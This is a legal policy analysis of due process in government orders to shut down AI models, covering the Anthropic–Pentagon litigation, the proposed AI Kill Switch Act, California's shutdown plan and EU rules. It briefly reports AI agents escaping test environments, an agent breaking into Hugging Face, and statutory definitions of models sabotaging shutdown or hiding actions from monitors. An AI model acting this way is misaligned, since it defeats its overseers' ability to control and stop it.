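The D.C. Circuit set the basic rule in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), holding that due process entitled Ralls to notice of the action, access to the unclassified evidence and an opportunity to rebut it, but not to see classified material. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon close to airspace the Navy used. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, ordered it to stop construction, and President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects. Ralls had put its case to the committee without learning what evidence it had to answer.

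The rule in *Ralls* would suit compute orders fairly well. Much of the evidence for such an order, such as network logs or safety test results, may be unclassified, and an agency could send it with the order. But the right can come late, as it did in *Ralls*, where the court ruled more than 21 months after the president's order.

In August 2026 the same court applied a similar rule to Hesai, a technology company that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". According to Lin's order, that decision requires the government to disclose its unclassified material and allow at least a written reply before attaching such a label, unless it shows a particular need for haste. Lin saw no principled reason to treat Anthropic differently. In its rehearing petition, Anthropic likewise argues that the September ruling conflicts with the D.C. Circuit's own precedents, according to Bot Mutiny's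 *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

Anthropic says it received the written determination under section 4713 on 19 March, 15 days after the notice and 10 days after it sued. Secrecy does not seem to explain the delay, because the government later filed the entire record behind the section 3252 designation on the public docket in San Francisco. A 15-day delay may be tolerable in a dispute over future contracts, but a developer whose model is offline would be unable to answer the case against it during that time.

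Customers had even less information, and what they first heard was wrong. Hegseth's post barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, but the formal designation covered only their work for the Department. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to a rival model. The government later argued that the court should not take the post literally because Hegseth plainly lacked the power to issue so broad an order. Contractors who read the post in February could not safely assume that it wasn't meant literally. A short official notice stating exactly what the order covered would have spared some of them trouble.

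### Expedited review with no deadline for a decision

The D.C. Circuit moved quickly at first, completing three rounds of written argument and a hearing within 41 days of refusing the stay, but it then took another 129 days to decide. By comparison, Lin ruled 28 days after the July hearing recorded in Parloff's *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The statute governing review of section 4713 designations limits the time a company has to file but sets no deadline for the court to rule.

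The Department continued with the exclusion during the litigation. In early March its chief information officer had ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. That period ended in early September, about three weeks before the D.C. Circuit decided whether the exclusion was lawful, so even a ruling for Anthropic would have come after the removal was due to be finished.

Commerce's June order lasted 18 days. The San Francisco court, the faster of the two, granted temporary relief 17 days after the suit was filed, while the D.C. Circuit took 28 days to rule on the stay alone. At that pace, a developer that sued on the first day of a similar suspension might have won temporary relief in San Francisco one day before the suspension ended. It would still have been waiting for a stay ruling if it had sued in the D.C. Circuit, where the AI Kill Switch Act would also send challenges.

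An instruction to "expedite" a case mostly brings the hearing forward. Legislators who want a ruling while it still matters have to set a deadline for it and specify what happens if the court misses it. Letting the order lapse would protect the developer, but it might allow a dangerous workload to restart. A safer default would require the agency to reissue the order, with current evidence and fresh reasons, whenever the court misses the deadline.

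## The AI Kill Switch Act: deadlines, appeal and notice to users

The AI Kill Switch Act would send challenges to the D.C. Circuit but set no deadline for a ruling. If the Secretary of Homeland Security missed the deadline to answer a company's request to reconsider an order, the request would count as refused. This is the Act's only rule for missed deadlines, and it favours the agency.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that during an internal test, an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants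 Congress to pass it before the new Congress convenes on 3 January, when it would otherwise lapse and need to be reintroduced.

Lieu's bill looks unlikely to pass soon. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Lieu's bill has not cleared committee. He will have more influence in January, when Democrats take control of the House and he becomes chair of their caucus. He also plans a broader AI safety bill before the end of the year, according to Saxena's *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill* (2026).

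The sponsors base their case partly on the June order against Anthropic. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu complained that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law", and Lieu said the government needed "clear authority and process". The bill would supply that authority and give a company more process than Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter did, though in some respects less than Commerce's own temporary denial orders, which have an end date.

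### What must happen before an order

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. That can mean sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a model down, or a model hiding its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring system. It can also mean unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage, or a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

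Officials could act only after an incident had happened, which should reduce the risk of error. But a loss of control could count as an incident even if it harmed no one. A coding agent that switched off a safety setting to finish a job might qualify, and the main limit on the Secretary's response would then be the requirement that it be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The Secretary would not have to find that milder measures were inadequate, although the Pentagon must do so before it excludes a supplier.

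Neither of the events the sponsors cite clearly meets the test. The Fable 5 jailbreak did not involve a model escaping anyone's control. The Hugging Face breach began during a test, and the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming is a deliberate search for a system's flaws. Broadband Breakfast and a CyberScoop opinion piece, *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, both pointed out this problem. The Secretary could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that a model leaves that environment when it breaks into another company. A court might accept that, but a developer would have a reasonable argument against it.

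Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, criticize kill-switch proposals more broadly, finding it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. H.R. 9917 specifies who decides but leaves the scope of an order mostly to the Secretary, who could suspend one account or shut down a whole model. Their criticism applies best to when an order is justified, because the bill's definition of lost control covers both a minor malfunction and a catastrophe.

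### Seven days to an answer from the agency

The bill sets three deadlines, and none of them pauses the order.

| Latest time | Step | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours after the order | The company petitions the Secretary to reconsider | None |
| Five days after the petition | The Secretary decides, or silence counts as refusal | Ends or changes only if the Secretary agrees |
| 60 days after the order | The company petitions the D.C. Circuit | None unless the court grants a stay |
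| No deadline | The D.C. Circuit rules | Ends if the court sets it aside |

A company would wait up to seven days for the agency's answer if it used its full 48 hours to file, or about five if it filed within the hour. Aviation law also sets 48 hours for filing and five days for review, but a separate safety board does the review.

Seven days is well within the 90 that the Supreme Court allowed in *Mallen*. But the only review is by the official who issued the order, and the company may not get a reply. The bill does not entitle it to a written explanation, the evidence or an oral hearing. Under *Ralls* it would probably have a right to the unclassified evidence, but it might have to file its petition before receiving it. This process is hard to reconcile with the prompt hearing required in *Barry*. The company's first proper hearing would probably be in the D.C. Circuit.

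Treating silence as refusal has one advantage for the company, which can go to court even if the agency never decides. But the judges may then have no explanation from the agency to examine. Congress could keep this rule and largely solve that problem by requiring the Secretary to send written reasons with every order.

The bill does not expressly require a company to petition the Secretary before going to court. But the D.C. Circuit normally treats an agency's decision as not yet final for a party that has asked the agency to reconsider it. A developer might therefore have to choose between petitioning the Secretary and suing at once, within two days of losing its product. If it petitioned and lost on day seven, it would have 53 days left to file in court.

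A company challenging an order in court would be in a stronger position than Anthropic was in June, because H.R. 9917, unlike export control law, does not exempt orders from the Administrative Procedure Act. The bill also does not remove judges' power to grant a stay.

The difficulty is that court review can be slow. In the Pentagon case, the D.C. Circuit gave judgment 200 days after Anthropic's petition. A developer that petitioned seven days after the Secretary's order and waited as long would get its ruling 207 days after the order.

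### An order with no end date

The bill doesn't set an expiry date for orders or require the Secretary to renew them or check whether the danger has passed. An order would last until the Secretary lifted it or the court set it aside. A California proposal would similarly leave orders in place until a court acts.

The 60-day limit on going to court matters more because nobody has to renew an order. Suppose a developer fixes the fault on day 70 and CISA leaves the order in place. The time for challenging the original order has passed, and there is no new decision to challenge. The developer could ask the Secretary to lift the order and try to sue over a refusal, but the bill provides no procedure for the request and no deadline for answering it. The developer might also argue that the order is no longer proportionate once the danger has gone. That is a sensible reading, but the bill applies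 the proportionality test to the action the Secretary orders and does not mention later review.

According to Saxena, Lieu said on 1 December that Congress should set broad standards in federal AI law and let agencies carry them out, because specific requirements could need revisiting as the technology changes. That is a good reason to let CISA adjust a threshold for computing power, but a weak one for omitting an expiry date, since a month offline costs a business much the same whatever chips it uses. CISA could put an end date in each order without any change to the bill, but a company could not require it to.

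### The price of disobeying

A company that defied an order would face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day. Defying it for the seven days the agency may take to answer could cost up to $140 million, and defying it for the 60 days allowed for going to court could cost up to $1.2 billion. The penalty could be lower, because the Secretary would have to consider the company's culpability and any good-faith efforts to comply. The bill applies only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. A company at that threshold could owe a full year of that revenue after 25 days.

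Running the model while waiting for a ruling would therefore be reckless for most developers. A very rich company might be able to afford the fines, but the Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a federal district court could then order the company to comply.

The Secretary must give reasonable notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing a fine. There is no such hearing before a shutdown, although a shutdown may well cost more than the fine. A developer that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a model would lose more revenue each day the model is offline than the maximum daily fine.

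The pressure to obey at once also creates a security problem. CyberScoop's opinion piece argues that a mandatory off switch is a weakness attackers could exploit, and compares it with the Clipper Chip, a 1993 government encryption device with built-in official access. The comparison is loose, since the company, not the government, would hold the switch. But a forged order could do a lot of damage, and the bill does not specify how a company should check that an order is genuine.

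### What users would learn

"As soon as practicable" after an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights, the numerical values that determine how it behaves, and the records of its operation. By the same deadline, it would have to confirm to the Secretary that it had complied and "notify to the extent practicable each operator or user" of the order and how far it might affect them.

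Commerce's June letter included no such duty, so this is a gain for customers. "To the extent practicable" is a reasonable limit on whom the company must reach, because a developer can email its account holders but may not know who uses an app that another firm built on its model. The bill does not require the other firm to pass the notice on.

The wording on timing is weaker. The bill does not specify how many hours a developer has to notify users, although Anthropic managed to tell its users the same evening in June. It also does not require notice before the shutdown. A developer could reasonably stop a dangerous model first and notify users afterwards, but a fixed time limit would prevent the notice from being delayed until the following week.

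The notice also need not give reasons, describe the incident or estimate how long the order will last. A hospital that uses a model to sort scans would learn that the government had stopped the model, but might not learn why. If the model had been concealing its actions from its developer, the hospital should probably recheck the previous week's scans.

The bill does not forbid the company to tell users more, but unlike Anthropic in June, a developer whose model had just caused $100 million of damage would have a strong incentive to send the shortest notice the law allowed. Users would have trouble getting the facts elsewhere, because the bill exempts from freedom-of-information laws the nonpublic information that companies submit to the Secretary. The Secretary must report the incident and the order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require its publication.

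The $20 million maximum penalty applies to the notice duty as well as the shutdown. But a minor violation does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A developer that told its users two weeks late might try to rely on this exception, though the notice would be of little use to them by then.

### Who could appeal

Only the company subject to the order could petition the Secretary or the D.C. Circuit. That may be tolerable when the order shuts down a whole model, since the developer has plenty of reason to fight it. It is much harder to defend when the order concerns one customer, because the developer would have little reason to appeal. The Secretary could require a developer to suspend an account or user that the Secretary identified as posing a risk of another incident, or even of a breach of the developer's own terms of service. The footnote in *O'Bannon*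 suggests that such a customer may have a right to some kind of hearing, but the bill does not provide one.

The customer might sue in a district court on constitutional grounds. The government would probably answer that Congress had assigned all review to the D.C. Circuit, where the bill gives the customer no right to file. Courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring every constitutional claim, so the customer might overcome that objection, but arguing about it would take time.

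A substitute service would help most customers more than an appeal. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the problem of business continuity within days of the bill's introduction. When CISA writes its rules on shutdown capability, it must consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. It must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. These duties apply to the rules but not expressly to each emergency order. The Secretary must fit an order to the incident but need not weigh its effects on the people who rely on the model.

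### Whether the bill covers a compute provider

The Secretary can issue orders to a company only if it meets three conditions. It must operate a covered AI system, or a larger system that incorporates one. It must offer that technology to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. Together with its affiliates, it must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. An AI system is covered only if developing it took more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices.

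A compute provider that only rents out machines probably doesn't meet the first two conditions, because its tenant operates the model and offers it to the public. A cloud company that sells access to someone else's model through its own service is more likely to be covered, if it earns enough from doing so. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Monique Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, similarly reads the bill as aimed at model developers and the "initial systems builders" who make the technology available. She thinks Congress may refine the wording.

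CISA could also change which companies and technology the bill covers. The bill requires it to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. CyberScoop's piece objects that this gives the agency too much discretion, and that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous an agent is. The second objection is reasonable, because a model released in June has no revenue from the previous calendar year. On a literal reading, the bill would therefore not have covered Fable 5 when Commerce acted against it. CISA could try to avoid that result by treating successive versions of a model as one technology, or by changing the definition.

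The bill also does not cover some of the workloads for which officials might most want a compute provider's help. In August Lieu said it would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own or rented machines (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He called them a difficult problem because a developer cannot recall or repair a model that other people have copied and altered. A company could still switch off the hardware it rents out, but the bill as written would probably not let the Secretary order this.

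## California's shutdown proposal and other legislative drafts

In 2024 California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which dealt mainly with developers. It would have required them to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they started training a very large model. A separate clause applied to companies operating large computing clusters. If a customer used enough computing power to train such a model, the operator would have had to record who the customer was and be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

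That clause required the ability to shut a customer down but gave no official the power to order it. The attorney general could sue over violations of the bill and ask a judge for an injunction. The clause applied to individual customers, so the other tenants of a data centre could have kept running. It did not require the operator to tell the customer why its machines had stopped. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by the risks of how people used them.

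The same year, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a model federal bill that would give officials time-limited emergency powers over AI. California's latest plan also includes an emergency power, but an order would last until a court acted, with no set end date.

Newsom returned to the subject after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents in 2026. His September executive order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The order asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not yet require one, CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November. The state's Government Operations Agency developed it in consultation with four outside experts and the Office of Emergency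 Services.

The report's recommendations have no legal force. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

### Orders against companies that refuse to act

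*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a plan that would require companies to develop verified protocols for containing their models, including shutting them down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The release justifies this power by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in other companies' systems.

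Lost Coast Outpost adds that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. If the final bill keeps that condition, the developer will normally have heard from the state before it receives an order. That would be better than an order without warning, and the condition would also spare companies that had already dealt with the problem themselves.

How much the condition protects a developer depends on what counts as refusing. David Sacks said that Anthropic had refused to act in June, but the company disputed the danger. A developer that disputes the state's evidence could look like one that is ignoring a real emergency. A bill could distinguish the two by requiring officials to state the danger and the repair they want, and to give the company a fixed time to answer, perhaps only an hour during an attack.

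Companies would also have to report most safety incidents within 48 hours, instead of the current 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours, as they do now, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). A developer's own report would often be better evidence than an outsider's account of a jailbreak, and it would let the company explain early what it had already done. But a company may report less candidly if it thinks the report could get its product suspended the same day.

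Independent auditors could supply another check. Under the plan, the state would license auditors and consider assigning them to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of the auditing nonprofit METR said that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Because that pressure would tend to make auditors too lenient, an auditor's warning that a model is dangerous deserves some weight. Such a warning could play part of the role that the grand jury's indictment played in *Mallen*. However, an auditor who approved a model months before an agent escaped could say little about that agent.

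### In force until a court acts

Under California's plan, a company could contest an order to change its safety practices before that order became binding, but a shutdown order would take effect immediately and stay in force while a court reviewed it.

There is a good case for this rule. If an order expired automatically after ten days, a dangerous system could restart because a judge had been too busy to review the order, without anyone having decided that the system was safe. If filing a lawsuit suspended the order, a developer could restart its model by suing and would have an incentive to prolong the case. Early in an emergency, the developer may also hold most of the evidence, so a short deadline could end an order that the state could have justified a few days later.

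But the rule makes the length of an order depend on the court's calendar and on what "acts" means. The Pentagon litigation gives a rough idea of the range, although those were federal cases about purchasing. Judge Lin in San Francisco granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction 17 days after it sued and ruled on most of its claims after 171 days. A developer with strong arguments might be offline for two or three weeks if a judge could pause a shutdown order early in the case, but it could be offline for almost six months if the order had to stay in force until final judgment.

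California judges can ordinarily pause an agency's decision during review unless they think a pause would be against the public interest. The state would argue in every shutdown case that it would be, and a judge with little technical knowledge who had read a frightening affidavit would probably agree. A shutdown bill should therefore say expressly that judges may grant full or partial interim relief. A judge could, for example, allow a model to run for hospitals while keeping the ban on autonomous agents.

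An order that lasts until a court acts will last indefinitely if nobody goes to court, and a small developer might not be able to pay for a lawsuit once its only product was offline. Legislators could instead require the state to ask a judge to confirm the order within a few days, which is closer to how restraining orders work. The developer would then get a hearing even if it could not afford to sue, and the order could remain in force until the judge ruled.

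The state also has a model for a quick hearing inside the agency. Sections 11460.10 to 11460.80 of California's Government Code let an agency that has adopted the procedure issue a temporary emergency decision when there is an immediate danger to public health, safety or welfare. If practicable, the agency must first give the target notice and a chance to be heard, which it can do by telephone. It must briefly explain the facts and law behind its decision. It must also begin a fuller proceeding within 10 days, even if a court is already reviewing the emergency decision.

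These rules would fit a shutdown order fairly well, because the danger would stay contained while the agency tested its own evidence. They would not be quite enough on their own, because the 10-day deadline applies only to starting the proceeding, and in *Barry* the Supreme Court required such proceedings to start and finish promptly. *Barry* concerned a state agency, so it would bind California directly.

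### Milder orders and customers

Letting companies contest milder orders before they take effect could unintentionally encourage shutdowns. Suppose an official believes that extra monitoring and a block on one feature would make a model safe. The developer could delay those measures by contesting them, but a shutdown would take effect at once. An official under pressure might choose the shutdown for that reason alone, even though it would do far more damage to the developer and its customers.

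Newsweek describes the plan as a layered system of interventions rather than a single on-off switch. The layers may reduce this problem, especially if some could also take effect immediately. Officials could then slow a model down, cut its internet access or suspend one account, and the company could contest the measure afterwards. The bill would still need to define a shutdown carefully, because cutting off one customer looks like a limited measure to the developer but is a complete shutdown for that customer.

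The plan would also let the state cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI, known as recursive self-improvement. An order to stop such internal research would harm the developer but usually wouldn't interrupt customers' work, so a court could more reasonably leave it in place for several weeks. The same procedure would be harder to defend for a model that thousands of businesses use.

The incident reports would go to government agencies, so they would not help a hospital whose scan-sorting model has just gone offline. A bill could require each shutdown order to include a short public notice for the developer to pass on to customers, covering what has stopped, the general reason and the date of the next decision. Officials could leave out technical details that would help an attacker.

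Parag Amin, a lawyer quoted by Newsweek, compares a mandatory kill switch to a fire extinguisher that a business must keep on the premises. The comparison is fair for the duty to build a shutdown mechanism, which is probably the least controversial part of the plan. But most of the procedural questions arise when the state operates the mechanism over the owner's objection, which the comparison does not cover.

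### The SAFE AI Act and related federal bills

Representatives Sara Jacobs (Democrat), Celeste Maloy (Republican) and Don Beyer (Democrat) published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs's office promises due process and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The announcement does not specify how long an emergency order could last, which court would review it or what users would be told.

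Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, this test would let officials act before an incident happens. They would then more often have to justify an order with a forecast, which makes an early hearing more valuable. The word "targeted" suggests that an order should reach no further than the danger, but a developer could rely on that limit in court only if the statute required it.

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately under the bill, while most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They object that 18 months is a very long wait given how fast AI is advancing. The bill would eventually place government evaluators inside AI companies and hold models to federal safety standards, which should make officials less likely to misjudge a model. The delay creates a problem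 for anyone who receives an early order, because the Secretary might have to decide without much of that help. Congress could reasonably want the emergency power in place first, but it could also make early orders expire sooner or require outside experts to check the evidence.

Hashim and colleagues compare the draft with two other bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Like the SAFE AI Act, both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they would rely on independent organisations for testing.

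Under Schiff's licensing approach, many disputes would arise before customers depend on the model. A developer refused approval may lose a lot of money, but no hospital has to stop work as a result. This advantage would disappear if a danger emerged after release, as it did with Fable 5, so a licensing law would still need separate rules for suspending a model already in use.

### Anthropic's draft bill

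Anthropic has also drafted a bill and circulated it privately in Congress. Politico obtained the draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

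The damage threshold in Anthropic's test is ten times the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, although that bill counts harm already done. The June order would have been hard to justify under Anthropic's test, because the government would have needed to show that the Fable 5 jailbreak was likely to lead to mass casualties or an attack causing $1 billion in damage.

Anthropic's draft invites suspicion because its test would have prevented the June order against the company. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. The second point seems right, since Lutnick's letter did not have to meet such a threshold. Whether that counts against the draft depends partly on one's view of the June order. An Anthropic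 spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June.

Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that other critics complained that the draft lets technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. That complaint is less persuasive, because the AI Kill Switch Act also uses a number of deaths, and Politico found that the draft's language mirrors California's existing AI laws. A numerical threshold at least gives a court something to test. But it does not ensure a quick hearing before a judge, and a developer shut down by mistake could lose months of business while proving that the risk never reached $1 billion.

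Anthropic's draft depends on evaluators whom the laboratories may pay, provided the payment does not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of the listed kind would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. That is slow for a danger described as imminent, because the 72 hours would start only when the assessment was complete, and California's limit for reporting such risks is 24 hours.

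### State and federal orders at the same time

Anthropic's draft would override some state AI laws, while the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would leave stronger state laws in place. If one of those three acts passed and California enacted its shutdown proposal, a developer could face federal and state orders over the same incident and would have to contest them separately. Anthropic has already faced this problem in the Pentagon dispute, where an injunction against one designation left the other in force.

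A state order could also have effects beyond the state. If California ordered a local developer to stop serving a model in California, and the developer could not reliably tell where its users were, it might have to switch the model off everywhere, much as Anthropic did in June. A hospital in Ohio would then lose its service because of an emergency decision by California officials. If state and federal laws both allow shutdowns, they could reduce the confusion by requiring the two governments to share their evidence and to reconsider their own orders promptly when the other lifts one.

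## European Union rules on restricting AI models and online services

The AI Act, a 2024 law, lets the European Union take an AI model off its market and gives the developer procedural rights. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, such as Claude. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms and other internet services, sets two time limits that the AI Act lacks.

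### A request to withdraw a model

*Article 93*, in the European Commission's online guide to the AI Act, sets out the main power. The Commission may ask a developer to restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". It may also ask for measures to reduce a risk, but only after a technical evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not attach that condition to a withdrawal, so on its face the Commission needs more evidence to ask for risk-reduction measures than to ask for removal. A court would probably expect good evidence for both, because EU law requires all such measures to be proportionate.

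A developer that refuses a request can be fined. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of yearly sales, as Stanciuc reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), or €15 million if that is more. For a company with yearly sales of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the top daily penalty in the AI Kill Switch Act.

The Commission may, but need not, hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before making a request. If the developer offers commitments that would reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Commerce Secretary Lutnick lifted the June order against Anthropic on a similar basis, but only after 18 days of restrictions. Article 93 sets no end date for a withdrawal.

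### Interim measures before a case opens

A newer rule, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), comes closer to an emergency order. It took effect in August and lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding, based on a first look at the evidence, that the developer broke the Act.

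This protection, which Anthropic did not have in June, may not help a developer much, because the AI Act requires companies with the most advanced models to look for serious dangers and limit them. The Commission could therefore often treat a dangerous flaw as evidence of a breach.

The regulation doesn't limit how long an interim measure may last or say when the Commission must open the main case. Its more detailed safeguards begin with the Commission's preliminary findings. A developer has at least 21 days to answer these findings and cannot see the file until it receives them. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can then normally read the documents without redactions if they agree to keep them confidential. This form of access would suit compute orders well, because the evidence may include another company's secrets. But a developer whose model is already off the market needs access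 in the first week and might have to wait months.

A developer could also question whether the Commission had the authority to give itself this power. The Commission based the regulation on two provisions of the AI Act that let it settle the details of model evaluations and of proceedings that may lead to fines. Ordering a model off the market seems to go beyond those details. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already covers withdrawal and that the regulation only makes it faster. But the developer would have a reasonable argument, because Article 93 lets the Commission "request" a measure, while the regulation lets it "order" one.

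### Reasons, remedies and a hearing

Article 94 of the AI Act sets out the procedural rights of developers of general-purpose models in a single sentence. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that it applies Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, a general EU law on unsafe and non-compliant products, to those developers with the necessary changes.

The text on EUR-Lex (2024), the EU's legal database, requires any measure to state "the exact grounds on which it is based". The authority must send the measure to the company without delay and explain the available remedies and their deadlines. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic gave no reasons, so it would not have met the requirement to state grounds.

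The authority must also normally give the company at least 10 working days to present its case before acting. If Commerce had followed that rule, counting from Monday 15 June, the period would have ended on 26 June, the day Lutnick first eased the actual order. Fable 5 would have stayed online in the meantime, which is acceptable only if the danger does not require action within two weeks.

In urgent cases, the authority may act before hearing the company, but it must then hear the company "as soon as possible" and review the measure promptly. US courts have reached much the same rule under the Constitution. Article 18 sets no deadline in days for either step, and it lets the authority review its own decision. The AI Kill Switch Act sets a five-day deadline but does not require written reasons. Legislators could require both a five-day deadline and written reasons, because the deadline is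 much more useful to a company that knows what it has to answer.

Article 18 also does not specify what happens if the promised hearing never takes place. The same regulation does specify the result of official inaction when customs officers hold a suspect product at the border. If the product-safety authority does not ask them within four working days to keep holding it, they must release it, provided the other formalities are complete.

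Article 94 does not extend this rule to AI models, and copying it directly would be risky because a dangerous model could restart if someone missed an email. Still, an agency can confirm with very little effort that it wants an order to continue, and requiring it to do so would identify orders that officials had forgotten or no longer thought necessary. Four working days also seems long enough for a second official to read the evidence.

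### Three months for a crisis, four weeks for a court order

Article 36 of the Digital Services Act lets the Commission require action from very large online platforms and search engines during a crisis. The act defines a crisis as extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. A board of national regulators must first recommend action. EU negotiators added the article late in the negotiations, in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. DSA Observatory's *The DSA’s crisis approach* describes the stir it caused among civil society groups.

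Actions required under Article 36 may last no more than three months. The Commission can extend them by up to three more if the board recommends it, and the natural reading is that it can do so only once. The Commission must publish its decision and report to the board at least monthly on how the measures are working. But the platform chooses the measures, so Article 36 is a poor basis for ordering a shutdown. Six months would also be far too long for a shutdown, because a suspended developer loses its product, while a platform that has to change how it recommends posts can keep operating.

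Under Article 51(3), a national regulator can ask a court to temporarily restrict users' access to an online service. The regulator must first exhaust its other powers under the article and require the company's management to submit a plan for ending the violation. The violation must still be causing serious harm, and it must involve a crime that threatens people's lives or safety.

Before going to court, the regulator normally has to describe the proposed restriction and give interested parties at least two weeks to comment. The company and anyone else with a legitimate interest can take part in the court case. A hospital that relied on the service would have a good claim to be heard, whereas the US Supreme Court denied the nursing-home residents in *O'Bannon* a right to a hearing.

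The restriction lasts four weeks. The court can allow the regulator to renew it for further four-week periods, up to a maximum number set by the court. With three renewals, a service could be inaccessible for 16 weeks before the regulator had to return to court. For each renewal, the regulator must find that the company has still not fixed the problem and that the restriction does not unduly block lawful information. It must also consider how many people have lost access and whether they have adequate alternatives. None of the American proposals described so far expressly requires officials to reassess these matters while an order is in force.

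This procedure is a last resort against a company that will not comply, and it is much too slow for an attack in progress. For urgent cases, Article 51 separately lets national regulators adopt interim measures, or ask a court for them, to avoid serious harm. It sets no time limit for these measures and leaves the detailed safeguards to national law. The four-week limit therefore does not cover urgent cases, where a suspension order is most likely.

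### Asking the EU courts for a stay

A developer can ask the General Court, the EU court that hears most challenges to Commission decisions, to annul a binding measure. The developer has two months from notification to file, plus 10 days that the court's rules allow for distance. Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, filing the case does not suspend the measure, but the court can suspend it if the circumstances require. Article 279 lets the court grant other interim relief, which could include allowing a model to keep running for hospitals.

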